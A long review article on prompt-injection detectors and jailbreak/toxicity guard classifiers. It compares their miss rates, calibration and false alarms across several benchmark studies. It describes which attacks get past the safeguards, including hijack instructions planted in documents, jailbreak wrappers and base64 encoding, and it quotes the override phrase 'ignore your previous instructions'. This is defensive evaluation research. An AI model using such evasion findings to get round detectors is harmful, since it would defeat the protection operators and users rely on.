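|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections (40%) | ProtectAI | 0.55 | 0.999 | 0.238 | 0.588 |
| | Prompt Guard 2 86M | 0.53 | 0.999 | 0.302 | 0.766 |
| | Prompt Guard 2 22M | 0.84 | 0.996 | 0.366 | 0.927 |
| | Qwen judge | 0.31 | 1.000 | – | 0.616 |
| Harmful instructions in documents (7%) | ProtectAI | 0.65 | 0.995 | 0.188 | 0.759 |
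| | Prompt Guard 2 86M | 0.22 | 0.998 | 0.062 | 0.907 |
| | Prompt Guard 2 22M | 0.90 | 0.996 | 0.066 | 0.982 |
| | Qwen judge | 0.47 | 1.000 | – | 0.849 |
| Hijack instructions in documents (16%) | ProtectAI | 0.69 | 0.993 | 0.239 | 0.850 |
| | Prompt Guard 2 86M | 0.69 | 0.998 | 0.159 | 0.997 |
| | Prompt Guard 2 22M | 0.97 | 0.996 | 0.159 | 0.995 |
| | Qwen judge | 0.81 | 1.000 | – | 0.992 |
| Jailbreaks (50%) | ProtectAI | 0.14 | 0.995 | 0.087 | 0.169 |
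| | Prompt Guard 2 86M | 0.01 | – | 0.028 | 0.059 |
| | Prompt Guard 2 22M | 0.08 | 0.990 | 0.159 | 0.364 |
| | Qwen judge | 0.08 | 1.000 | – | 0.315 |

Miss rates range from 0.01 to 0.97, but *S* is always at least 0.99. Biswas mainly concludes that these detectors are confident wherever they miss. *S* varies so little partly because all three classifiers have low thresholds, which force it above 0.97.

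All four detectors did well on jailbreaks. ProtectAI's detector may have done so partly by memorizing examples, since Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* lists the same jailbreak dataset among its training data. The card also includes a warning that the model does not detect jailbreaks, so its 86% catch rate here is probably weak evidence of how well it would detect jailbreaks from other sources.

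Results on direct injections were much worse, even though Biswas had set the thresholds on benign prompts from the same dataset. The dataset comes from the software company deepset, whose *How to Prevent Prompt Injections* explains that translations were added because switching language could get an injection past a detector. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets*, a review by the security vendor HiddenLayer, labels the dataset "use with caution". Most of the dataset's injections try to provoke politically biased speech, and they are in English, German and French. Protect AI built its detector for English only, so language may account for some of the misses. Some labels are also doubtful, such as the one marking "generate c++" as an injection.

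Still, a separate test on the same data showed a similar weakness. astoreyai's *NSPL DeBERTa Prompt Injection Detector v1*, the model card for a version of ProtectAI's detector fine-tuned on deepset's prompts, reports that the original detector caught only 36.7% of the attacks.

All four detectors had their highest miss rate on hijack instructions, which redirect the model without adding harmful content. Prompt Guard 2's smaller model missed 97% of them. The larger model missed 69%, but only 22% of harmful instructions in the same kind of document. Among those harmful instructions, the larger model missed 10 of 30 scams and 3 of 30 pieces of misinformation. ProtectAI's detector missed more misinformation (24 of 30) than scams (15 of 30).

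The Prompt Guard 2 results on hijacks fit the models' stated purpose. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*, the models flag text that explicitly attempts to override earlier instructions. Meta dropped a separate label for text that might cause unintended instruction-following because it found detecting such text too broad a goal to be useful. A line asking for a reply in emoji need not mention earlier instructions. Meta can therefore reasonably say that many hijacks lie outside the models' scope, but a developer who takes a near-zero score to mean there is no injection would be wrong about those hijacks.

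### The low calibration error on documents

On harmful instructions in documents, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model had a pooled ECE of 0.062 and an attack-only error of 0.907. Biswas argues that this ECE would pass a standard calibration audit, but it is barely better than the 0.072 that a detector that scored every input zero would get.

On hijacks, both Prompt Guard 2 models also have a pooled ECE close to that of an all-zero detector. Each model's figure is 0.159, and an all-zero detector's would be 0.162 because attacks make up 150 of the 928 inputs in that slice. The larger model's pooled ECE is more than twice as high on hijacks as on harmful instructions, mainly because Biswas put more hijacks in the test. ProtectAI's detector has a higher pooled ECE than an all-zero detector in both document slices, at 0.188 and 0.239, because it gave high scores to many benign documents.

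An attack-only error of 0.907 means that the attacks scored 0.093 on average. Calibrated scores could produce such a figure if discrimination were weak, but the AUROC rules this out. Let *μ* be the base rate, *a* the average score of attacks, *σ* the standard deviation of all scores, and *p* and *p′* the scores of two inputs drawn at random. If the scores are calibrated, then

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac12+\frac{\mathbb{E}|p-p'|}{4\mu(1-\mu)}\;\le\;\frac12+\frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt3\,\mu(1-\mu)},\qquad \sigma^2=\mu(a-\mu)$$

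The inequality holds because two random draws from any distribution differ on average by at most $2\sigma/\sqrt3$. With *μ* = 0.072 and *a* = 0.093, a calibrated detector could have an AUROC of at most 0.67, but the measured AUROC is 0.894. The model ranks these attacks well above most benign documents but scores them far too low.

For hijacks, the average score alone shows that the model was miscalibrated. A calibrated model's scores on attacks must average at least the base rate, which was 0.162, but this model's averaged 0.003.

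The published figures also show how the model would have performed at the common threshold of 0.5. If *A* is the attack-only error and *B* is the Brier score on attacks,

$$\text{share of attacks scoring 0.5 or more}\;\le\;1+A-2B$$

If *q* = 1 − *p*, then $1+q-2q^2$ is at least 1 for every attack scoring 0.5 or more and never negative for the others, so its average is at least the share of attacks scoring 0.5 or more. With *A* = 0.907 and *B* = 0.893, no more than 7 of the 60 attacks can have scored that high. An application with a threshold of 0.5 would have missed at least 88% of the harmful instructions, compared with 22% at Biswas's threshold of 0.004. On hijacks, it would have missed at least 149 of 150.

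### False alarms at the same thresholds

The low thresholds caught more attacks but also flagged far more than 1% of benign inputs in most of the other slices.

| Detector | Benign prompts in the jailbreak slice | Benign documents | Harmless prompts with words typical of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | 1.3% | 39.7% | 46.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 16.6% | 14.5% | 19.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 19.6% | 2.7% | 13.0% |
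| Qwen judge | 8.8% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

An operator would probably not accept a detector that blocks 40% of ordinary documents, or even 15%, so Biswas also reset the thresholds to flag 1% of the benign documents. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model then missed 68% of harmful instructions, up from 22%, and 96% of hijacks, up from 69%. ProtectAI's detector missed at least 98% of attacks in both document slices, and the smaller Prompt Guard 2 model missed every hijack.

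ProtectAI's detector couldn't have done well at any threshold. Its AUROC was 0.44 on harmful instructions in documents and 0.42 on hijacks, so benign documents tended to score higher than attacked ones. Qwen had an AUROC of 0.91 on hijacks and hardly any false alarms on documents, which suggests its threshold was too high for hijacks.

### Whether the missed attacks worked

A missed attack does no damage if the model behind the detector does not follow it. Biswas gave all 210 document injections to two small language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B, as outside content to summarise. The system prompt had no defence against injection. A program checked four categories of injection for a visible sign of success, such as emoji or non-English text, and another language model judged the other three. Biswas also ran the benign documents without injections and subtracted the rate at which the same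 signs appeared, which was close to zero.

About 41% of the injections worked on the 7B model and 43% on the 3B model. The table divides them by whether each detector missed or caught them.

| Detector (share of all injections missed) | Target | Success among missed | Success among caught | Share of working attacks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI (68%) | 7B | 38% | 46% | 64% |
| | 3B | 43% | 43% | 68% |
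| Prompt Guard 2 86M (56%) | 7B | 44% | 37% | 60% |
| | 3B | 41% | 45% | 53% |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M (95%) | 7B | 42% | 27% | 97% |
| | 3B | 44% | 18% | 98% |

The two larger detectors missed 53% to 68% of the attacks that worked. These rates are close to their miss rates on all injections, as expected if detection were unrelated to whether an attack works. Biswas concludes that the detectors offer no selective protection, meaning that the attacks they miss are not mainly ones that would have failed anyway.

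The samples are too small to prove that missed and caught attacks succeed at the same rate. For ProtectAI's detector and the 7B target, the success rate of missed attacks could plausibly be anywhere from 22 percentage points lower to 6 points higher than that of caught attacks. The figures for attacks caught by the smaller Prompt Guard 2 model mean very little because it caught only 11.

A successful injection also isn't necessarily harmful. The 30 attacks with emoji instructions succeeded every time on both models and account for about a third of all successes. Biswas counted a scam injection as successful if the output contained its keyword or link, so a summary that merely described the planted text might have counted too. The test shows that many confident misses change a model's output, but it doesn't measure how much damage they would do in a real application.

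The study has other limits. It has one author, and all its indirect injections use short documents from a single benchmark, BIPIA. The subset that produced the 0.062 figure contains only 60 attacks. The study tested small open classifiers but no commercial services or frontier language models. The attacks were fixed in advance, and Biswas found that automated rewording raised the miss rates of both larger detectors.

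### Other tests of the same detectors

The closest thing to a replication is *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, October 2026), in which Liu tested fifteen detectors, including all three of Biswas's classifiers, and two language-model judges. Besides BIPIA, Liu used AgentDojo, which simulates office, travel and banking tasks, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline.

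Both agent benchmarks include the tool calls that solve each task. Liu ran these calls without a language model to collect benign tool outputs, then planted an attack in the simulated data and ran them again. Liu labelled any AgentDojo output that changed as injected. An earlier attempt, which searched the outputs for the exact text of the injection, had labelled every output carrying one type of attack as benign because AgentDojo changes the line breaks in longer texts.

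Liu set a separate threshold for each benchmark so that every detector flagged 1% of that benchmark's benign inputs. The results are therefore comparable with Biswas's results at the reset thresholds, not with those at the fixed thresholds. The table gives miss rates for the detectors that Biswas also tested and for five others.

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | 99.5% | 89.9% | 99.3% |
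| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 30.6% | 42.1% | 89.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 39.1% | 39.2% | 68.3% |
| Qwen judge, also given the user's request | 42.6% | 45.7% | 85.1% |
| PIGuard | 97.9% | 47.3% | 4.9% |
| Prismor | 27.8% | 84.8% | 96.0% |
| Sheltron | 79.9% | 4.8% | 42.8% |
| Wolf Defender | 26.2% | 9.2% | 96.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 17.8% | 0.0% | 62.3% |

Liu confirms on BIPIA that Biswas's classifiers miss most indirect injections when false alarms are kept rare. ProtectAI's detector again usually ranked attacked texts below benign ones, with an AUROC of 0.32. However, the smaller Prompt Guard 2 model did better than the larger one on Liu's version of BIPIA, though it had done worse in every slice of Biswas's fixed-threshold test. Liu included code, placed injections at the start, middle or end of the text, and kept the unrelated-task instructions that Biswas had discarded as harmless. Any of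 these differences might explain the reversal.

Prompt Guard 2 did much better on AgentDojo, where the larger model missed 31% of injections. AgentDojo's attacks include explicit orders to the model, such as "ignore your previous instructions", and Meta designed the detector to find such orders. In Meta's own AgentDojo test, the larger model prevented 81% of attacks at a setting that reduced the agent's usefulness by 3%, compared with 22% for ProtectAI's detector.

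The two Prompt Guard 2 models also flagged at most 0.6% of benign tool outputs at a threshold of 0.5. ProtectAI's detector flagged 30% of benign AgentDojo outputs, and because one false alarm can stop a whole task, it would have blocked 69% of tasks. Tasks averaged about 3.5 outputs each, so if false alarms were independent, they would block $1-0.7^{3.5}$, or about 71%, of tasks.

Fomin trained classifiers on 18 datasets and also tested existing detectors. Prompt Guard 2 missed 63% of indirect injections and had a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. ProtectAI's detector missed 92% and had a false-alarm rate of 4.2%. Both results support Biswas's finding that these detectors are weak on indirect attacks.

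Prompt Guard 2 missed 52% of the jailbreaks in Fomin's data, but the larger model missed 1% of those in Biswas's. Biswas's low threshold can't fully explain the difference. The attack-only error was 0.059, so no more than 12% of Biswas's jailbreaks can have scored below 0.5, because each of those would add more than 0.5 to the total error. Biswas's jailbreaks must also have been easier to detect. On a private set of English jailbreaks, Meta reports that the larger model missed 2.5% and the smaller one 11.3% at a 1% false-alarm rate. The good jailbreak results therefore hold for some collections of prompts but not for others.

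The results of a language-model judge depend heavily on its instructions. Fomin gave Llama-3.1-8B four versions of the instructions for spotting indirect injections. Its miss rate ranged from 89%, with 1.4% false alarms, to 7%, with 18.9% false alarms. The version with the fewest misses flagged 91% of benign BIPIA emails. Liu asked a Qwen judge to look for unrequested actions and tasks, and it caught only 1% of the BIPIA attacks that change how the model answers, the group that includes Biswas's hijacks. Biswas used a single prompt, so the 81% miss rate of Biswas's judge on hijacks reflects that prompt as much as the model.

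### Newer detectors

Some newer detectors can catch hijacks. At a 1% false-alarm rate, Sheltron caught 87% of the BIPIA attacks that change how the model answers. PIGuard also detected attacks in this group. These results count against Biswas's view that the weakness is structural, if "structural" means that every detector of this general kind must have it.

Liu found 1,116 BIPIA inputs in PIGuard's published training data, which makes its success on that benchmark less impressive. None of the attacks in Liu's main test were among those inputs, but the test attacks came from the same collection and appeared in the same kinds of text. PIGuard missed 98% of the attacks in AgentDojo. Horizon-Labs's detector had the lowest miss rates on both agent benchmarks. Its developers had trained it on tool outputs with planted instructions, but Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in its five training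 sources that contain agent or tool-output injections.

Nearly every detector in Liu's study missed most instructions to do an unrelated harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of these, Meta's older Prompt Guard 1 caught 39%, and no other approach caught more than 20%. Biswas would not count many of these instructions as attacks, so whether this is a serious gap depends on the application.

Attacks can also work without an explicit instruction, for example through a misleading element on a web page. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for web-browsing agents, found that detectors largely failed on such attacks, though some were moderately to highly accurate on explicit instructions. *INFUSE* (2026), which tested 19 language models as agents, also found that safety classifiers made for chat transferred poorly to injections planted in an agent's environment.

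*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models miss far fewer injections. Its benchmark has 38,675 pairs of web pages, and the pages in each pair differ only in whether they contain an injection. Most of the injections come from real websites. The table gives results for the HTML version of the test pages, with miss rates calculated from the reported accuracy and false-alarm rates.

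| Detector | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 1% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, trained on this benchmark | 2% | 1% |

The method of collecting attacks favours these models. Chen and colleagues started with pages flagged by an existing classifier or a list of suspicious phrases. Three frontier models then voted twice on whether each page contained an injection, and only pages with at least four yes votes out of six were kept. GPT-5.5 was one of the voters, so its low miss rate partly reflects how the pages were selected. Injections that all current detectors miss would rarely have entered the benchmark. BrowseSafe-Guard, a small detector that the team trained on other pairs from the same collection, also benefits from having trained on similar data.

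Linear probes, which read a language model's internal activations instead of the text, have reached AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98 on held-out data from long agent conversations. But *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* found that simple statistics about the conversation, with no information about the injection, scored 0.91 to 0.98 in the standard evaluation. Most of that performance came from position, because injected and clean examples tended to occur at different points in a conversation.

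Most of these later tests measured how many attacks detectors miss, and Liu did not measure how low the missed attacks scored. Biswas's finding about confidence therefore has much less independent support than the finding that miss rates are high on indirect injections.

At least one detector was unsure about many of the attacks it missed. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested a model trained to give calibrated decisions on Tensor Trust, a benchmark in which attackers try to make a language model grant access without the right code. The AUROC was 0.953, but F1 was only 0.095 at a threshold of 0.5, because the median score of successful attacks was 0.40. A threshold just below 0.40 would have caught half of them, and sending borderline scores to a reviewer could also have caught many. The comparison with Biswas is loose, since this model judged from the response whether an attack had succeeded, while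 Biswas's detectors judged the incoming text.

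## What tests of jailbreak and toxicity classifiers found

Jailbreak and toxicity classifiers judge whether a request or reply is harmful. That should be easier than finding a planted instruction, because a request for help with a crime is harmful wherever it appears, while an instruction like "answer in French" may be harmful only in some contexts. The classifiers still miss many harmful items, and their calibration error is again a poor guide to how many they miss.

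### Nine guard models on twelve datasets

Liu and colleagues ran the first broad audit of these classifiers' calibration, testing nine guard models on twelve public datasets. On one set of prompts, Meta's Llama Guard and Llama Guard 3 and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for replies, both above Liu and colleagues' 10% threshold for poor calibration.

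These averages hide large differences between datasets. The table shows the original Llama Guard on the seven prompt sets, in order of ECE.

| Prompt set | Share harmful | ECE | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 31% | 9.0% | 28.9% | 8.4% |
| ToxicChat | 13% | 11.0% | 53.0% | 1.4% |
| XSTest | 44% | 20.5% | 17.0% | 15.2% |
| WildGuardMix | 44% | 28.6% | 60.9% | 2.4% |
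| Aegis | 65% | 29.6% | 39.9% | 3.2% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100% | 32.6% | 13.0% | – |
| HarmBench | 100% | 68.1% | 49.8% | – |

The average ECE is 28.5%, which is close to the figures for WildGuardMix and Aegis, but three times the lowest figure and less than half the highest. Without the two datasets that contain only harmful prompts, the average would be 19.7%.

ECE and the miss rate don't rise together. Llama Guard had its lowest miss rate on SimpleSafetyTests, where its ECE was the second highest. On ToxicChat, a set of real prompts from a public chatbot demo, its ECE was the second lowest, but it missed more than half of the toxic prompts. A classifier that labeled every ToxicChat prompt safe with full confidence would have an ECE of 12.7%, only slightly worse than Llama Guard's 11.0%. Llama Guard 2 and 3 had even higher ECEs, 15.9% and 14.5%, and missed 63% and 50% of the toxic prompts.

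The same thing happened with replies. Across the four main sets of replies, Llama Guard had both its lowest ECE (14.2%) and its highest miss rate (67%) on WildGuardMix, where only 17% of the replies were harmful.

On HarmBench, by contrast, misses alone cannot explain the high ECE, assuming that the ECE and the miss rate come from the same scores. When every prompt is harmful, a prompt scored *p* adds 1 − *p* to its bin's error if the guard misses it and subtracts 1 − *p* if the guard catches it, so ECE can't exceed the attack-only error. Misses made up 49.8% of the prompts, so they can account for at most 49.8 of the 68.1 points. At least 18 points must come from prompts that Llama Guard caught, so the scores of those prompts averaged no more than 0.64.

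### Jailbreak prompts and replies from different models

Liu and colleagues also tested the guards on HarmBench prompts that attack programs had rewritten as jailbreaks. WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8%, the best result, but an ECE of 34.9%. This looks like a guard that is usually right and badly overconfident when it is wrong, but the arithmetic doesn't support that reading. If *TP* is the number of harmful prompts caught and *E* is the number of errors of both kinds, then

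$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+E}=0.928\quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{E}{TP}=0.155\quad\Rightarrow\quad\text{error rate}\le\frac{0.155}{1.155}=13.4\%$$

Confidence can't exceed 100%, so overconfident verdicts can add no more to ECE than the error rate. At least 21.5 of the 34.9 points therefore come from underconfident verdicts. Either WildGuard was unsure about many jailbreaks that it classified correctly, or the F1 and the ECE come from different outputs. Either way, the 34.9% ECE is not good evidence of confident misses.

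All six guards that can classify both prompts and replies had a higher ECE on the jailbreak prompts (35% to 69%) than on the models' replies to them (12% to 31%). Liu and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks change prompts more than they change replies. Prompt length doesn't seem to be the cause, because Llama Guard's ECE was between 66% and 77% for short, medium and long jailbreaks. The mix of harmful and benign items probably contributes. HarmBench prompts are meant to elicit harmful output, so there are few if any benign prompts to dilute the errors, while the replies include many refusals.

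A guard's ECE also varied with the model that wrote the reply. Llama Guard's ECE ranged from 10.5% on replies from Llama 2 to 49.4% on replies from Solar. Its F1 was also lowest on the Llama 2 replies, at 44.4%, probably because Llama 2 refused more often, which left fewer harmful replies to miss.

Most guards had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.0% on replies from GPT-4 and Claude 2 because the attacks failed and the replies were clear refusals. These perfect scores show only that the guards can recognise a refusal.

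Each of the ten main groups contained only 33 to 69 replies, sorted into 15 bins, so chance accounts for some of the variation. Liu and colleagues attribute the rest partly to training data. Llama Guard's developers trained it on replies from Meta's own models, while WildGuard's developers used replies from a wider range of models.

Guard models that classify replies may also be influenced by the prompt. Liu and colleagues replaced each of 200 replies with a single space, which should be safe whatever the user asked. Llama Guard 3 gave these blank replies an average 63% probability of being safe after harmless prompts, but only 16% after harmful ones. A guard model might therefore give a harmful reply to an innocent-looking prompt too low a harm score, although this experiment didn't include any such replies.

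### Newer guards

Meta and the Allen Institute released the newest of these guards in 2024. In September 2026, Lek and colleagues compared their own guard, LLaDA-Guard, with several later ones, including Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and Meta's Llama Guard 4. Qwen3Guard had an average ECE of 13.8%. A newer version of a guard was not always better. Llama Guard 4 had a slightly lower average F1 than Llama Guard 3 (75.8% against 78.1%), and its F1 on ToxicChat was only 51%.

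In the same comparison, the smallest version of Google's ShieldGemma ranked harmful replies well but rarely flagged them. On the SafeRLHF set, its area under the precision-recall curve was 90.9%. Like AUROC, this measures ranking across all thresholds. But at a threshold of 0.5, its F1 was 26.2%. If nearly all its flags were correct, which is likely given its good ranking, it missed about 85% of the harmful replies. Most of these replies probably scored above most of the safe ones but below 0.5, so a lower threshold would have caught many of them.

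### General-purpose models as moderators

Hu designed Safety-Flag to separate the two kinds of error, which are hard to compare across datasets with different shares of harmful items. It contains 198 to 200 items from each of seven public benchmarks, and about half of the items are harmful. The model answers "A" to flag an item or "B" to pass it, and its confidence is the probability of the chosen letter relative to the other. The table gives results for the six general-purpose models Hu tested as moderators.

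| Model | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Pooled ECE | ECE on harmful items | ECE on benign items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 9% | 19% | 0.126 | 0.080 | 0.172 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 54% | 10% | 0.127 | 0.310 | 0.063 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 8% | 27% | 0.168 | 0.073 | 0.264 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26% | 15% | 0.195 | 0.250 | 0.139 |
| Mistral-7B | 10% | 40% | 0.197 | 0.085 | 0.322 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 85% | 0.368 | 0.030 | 0.730 |

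Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo-2-7B have almost the same pooled ECE, but OLMo missed six times as many harmful items. Hu left Qwen2.5-32B out of the official ranking because its runs used mixed numerical precision and only one random seed. Among the ranked models, OLMo therefore has both the lowest pooled ECE and the highest miss rate. Harmful and benign items are balanced, so a large benign majority can't explain why OLMo's ECE is low despite its misses. It is low mainly because OLMo assigned lower confidence to its verdicts.

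ECE on harmful items can be just as misleading. Llama-3.1-8B has the best ECE in that column, 0.030, because it flagged nearly everything, much like the made-up detector that scores every input 1. An evaluator who used only this column would choose the moderator that blocks the most harmless content.

Comparing ECE with the error rate gives a rough idea of how confident the errors were. Qwen2.5-7B was wrong on 20.5% of items and had an ECE of 0.195. We would expect the two figures to be this close if nearly every verdict, right or wrong, had a confidence near 100%. OLMo was wrong on 32% of items, but its ECE was only 0.127. On harmful items, it was right 46% of the time and had an ECE of 0.310, so its average confidence can't have been above 77%. OLMo missed twice as many harmful items as Qwen2.5-7B but was much less certain about them.

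Swapping the letters for "flag" and "do not flag" in the prompt can change these error rates drastically, as Hu found on three benchmarks. On Ethics, a set of short descriptions of moral and immoral actions, OLMo's miss rate fell from 80% to 2% and its false-alarm rate rose from 3% to 73%. Gemma's miss rate on the same set rose from 6% to 46%, and Llama's false-alarm rate on XSTest fell from 97% to 33%. Some of what looks like a judgment about harm is evidently a bias toward one letter. Repeating the original prompt with new random seeds would not reveal this bias, because the error rates hardly changed between seeds.

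### Dedicated guards and implicit toxicity

Hu also ran four dedicated guards on six of the benchmarks, leaving out Ethics because guards for harmful content aren't meant to judge whether an action is moral.

| Guard | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 11% | 13% | 0.092 |
| Aegis 7B | 17% | 19% | 0.076 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 35% | 5% | 0.155 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 4% | 0.178 |
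| General-purpose models (average) | 18% | 33% | 0.205 |

All four guards raised fewer false alarms than the average general-purpose model and had a lower ECE. But ShieldGemma missed 50.2% of harmful items and Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5%, compared with 18.2% for the general-purpose models. Choosing by ECE would favor ShieldGemma over the average general-purpose model, even though ShieldGemma missed nearly three times as many harmful items. The low miss rates of WildGuard and Aegis should be treated with some caution, because each guard's training data overlaps with the benchmark of the same name.

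One of the six benchmarks, ToxiGen, tests implicit toxicity, meaning hostile statements about a group that contain no slurs or swearing. One item is the claim that public schools should exclude disabled children. Hu gives the guards' miss rates only as averages over all six benchmarks, so the figures for ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 don't show how well either detects implicit toxicity.

On ToxiGen alone, the general-purpose model OLMo missed 72% of the toxic statements, including the one about disabled children, and Qwen2.5-7B missed 28%. The other four general-purpose models missed at most 5%, but Mistral and Llama did so by also flagging most of the harmless statements (61% and 94%). Both flagged a person's account of coming out to their parents. Qwen2.5-32B had the best balance, missing 5% of the toxic statements and flagging 19% of the harmless ones.

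OLMo also had a high miss rate and a moderate ECE on ToxiGen. It got about 63% of the items right and had an ECE of 0.156, so its average confidence was at most 79%. OLMo had difficulty recognising implicit toxicity, but many of its verdicts were not close to certain.

### Whether a score predicts which jailbreaks work

As with injections, an operator most needs a classifier to catch the jailbreaks that work. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a score that detects harmful prompts also catches successful jailbreaks.

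Luo and colleagues' main score comes from Active Attention Probing, which inserts a short learned sequence at a fixed place before the user's prompt. The method measures the language model's attention to this sequence, meaning how heavily the model draws on those positions when it processes the end of the input. A set of decision trees turns these measurements into a score from 0 to 1. The method was trained only to separate harmful prompts from safe ones.

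One test used 100 harmful and 100 benign requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark. Each request appeared once in plain form and once inside a jailbreak wrapper, which is text intended to get it past the model's refusals. Llama-3.1-8B answered all of them, and Llama Guard 3 classified each reply as harmful or not. Wrapping raised the share of harmful requests that produced a harmful reply from 5% to 27%. It also made harmful requests harder to distinguish from benign ones, lowering the AUROC from 0.936 to 0.803.

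Among the 100 wrapped harmful requests, the 27 that succeeded tended to score lower than the 73 that failed. The AUROC for telling successes from failures was 0.220 (95% interval 0.109 to 0.343), which means a successful jailbreak scored below a failed one about 78% of the time. The table shows how this would affect a filter set to flag about 5% or 10% of benign prompts.

| Intended false-alarm rate | Failed jailbreaks blocked | Successful jailbreaks blocked | Miss rate, all 100 | Miss rate, 27 successful |
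|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42.5% | 14.8% | 65% | 85% |
| 10% | 80.8% | 29.6% | 33% | 70% |

At the 10% setting, an ordinary evaluation would show the filter missing a third of harmful prompts, but it misses more than two thirds of successful jailbreaks. It still does better than blocking prompts at random, stopping about 2.6 times as many successful jailbreaks at the 5% setting (four of 27).

Scores read from Qwen and Mistral models also ranked Llama's successful jailbreaks below its failed ones, with AUROCs of 0.172 and 0.292. The pattern therefore can't be explained entirely by scores being high for requests that the same model recognises as harmful and refuses. Luo and colleagues hypothesise that wrappers weaken the signs of harm that the score relies on and separately make the model more willing to comply.

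Some of the reversal comes from differences between wrappers. When Luo and colleagues compared successes and failures within each of the five wrapper types, the AUROC rose to 0.333, still below chance. Three of the types produced only two successes each. The result was also weaker for another target, Mistral, which complied with 70% of the wrapped requests. The scores could not predict which ones.

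The reversal applies to scores read from inside a language model, not to every classifier. When Llama Guard scored the same wrapped requests, its AUROC for predicting which ones would succeed was 0.507, almost exactly chance. On 350 jailbreaks from another dataset, WildJailbreak, it was 0.625. The chance-level result resembles what Biswas found for injections, where missed attacks worked about as often as caught ones. In both cases, the overall miss rate roughly matches the miss rate on attacks that work, which would not be true for Active Attention Probing.

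### Jailbreak scores on unfamiliar data

Luo and colleagues also measured how well the score detects harmful prompts on data unlike its training set. On WildJailbreak, its ranking of prompts worsened much less than its calibration did, with AUROC falling from 0.985 to 0.850 and ECE rising from 0.045 to 0.366. Its F1 at a threshold of 0.5 fell from 0.925 to 0.559.

A threshold set for a target false-alarm rate on familiar benign prompts caught 3% of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts. The best threshold for that dataset at the same target rate would have caught 25%. WildJailbreak's benign prompts scored in a different range, so the old threshold no longer produced the intended false-alarm rate.

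Another experiment by Luo and colleagues shows how a badly matched benign set can invalidate a jailbreak test. Attackers sometimes encode a request, for example in base64, which represents text as a string of letters and digits that people can't easily read. When Luo and colleagues encoded only the harmful prompts, the score appeared to work well, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.89. A simple statistic on the mix of characters did even better, at 0.997 or more, without any information about harm. When they encoded the benign prompts too, the score's AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52, because it had been detecting the encoding.

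### How far to trust the judge

Reported jailbreak success rates depend on the judge that labels attacks as successful, which is usually another safety classifier. Luo and colleagues tried several attack methods and had more than one judge label the replies. For Best-of-N, which tries many random variations of a prompt, Llama Guard 3 labeled 94% of attacks as successful and a Qwen3 model labeled 26%. For PAIR, which uses a second language model to rewrite the prompt, the figures were 52% and 7%.

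The main reversal does not depend on this choice. Qwen3 counted only 14 of the 27 wrapped requests as successful, but the AUROC was again 0.220. However, no human checked the labels blind to the judges' answers.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) compared four automated judges with human labels on replies from four models under five kinds of attack. On average, the judges did slightly better than chance. The labels cover 6,642 replies, all of which a separate judge had flagged as harmful. People agreed with that judge on only 1,437 of them, or 22%.

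This selection made labelling affordable, but it limits the results. Replies that one judge misclassified are probably harder than average for the others, so the accuracy figures may be too pessimistic for ordinary replies. The data also leave out any harmful reply that the separate judge scored as safe. The study therefore provides strong evidence of false alarms by judges but little evidence about their confident misses.

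A classifier's confidence may not indicate how reliable its judgments are either. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) tested twelve language models with plain harmful requests and with the same requests inside jailbreak templates. A classifier judged the replies, and one person rechecked about 80 per model. Pal measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Across the twelve models, the correlation between the classifier's average confidence and kappa was 0.31, which is not statistically significant.

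Pal concludes that the judge's confidence does not help predict its errors, but the data are too weak to show this. With twelve models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.32 to 0.75. The comparison also uses one average per model, so it can't show whether the judge's confident verdicts on a single model's replies were more reliable than its less confident ones.

Pal gives much clearer evidence that judges do worse on models that are easier to attack. The correlation between kappa and the success rate of the jailbreak templates was −0.96. Kappa was 0.91 for Gemini-2.5-Pro, where 9% of wrapped requests succeeded, and 0.71 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, where 71% did. If the rechecked replies were typical, these values mean the person and the judge disagreed on about 1 reply in 80 for Gemini and 11 in 80 for Qwen. Nearly a third of Qwen's replies to wrapped requests were neither clear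 refusals nor clear compliance, which probably made them hard to judge.

### When a miss is a disagreement about policy

An apparent miss may not be a classifier error if the reply is unclear or if the classifier's policy is narrower than the test's. ShieldGemma missed most of the harmful items in the BeaverTails benchmark, which has 14 categories, but ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm. These are real misses for an operator who needs all 14 categories, though many of them are not for an operator who cares only about ShieldGemma's four.

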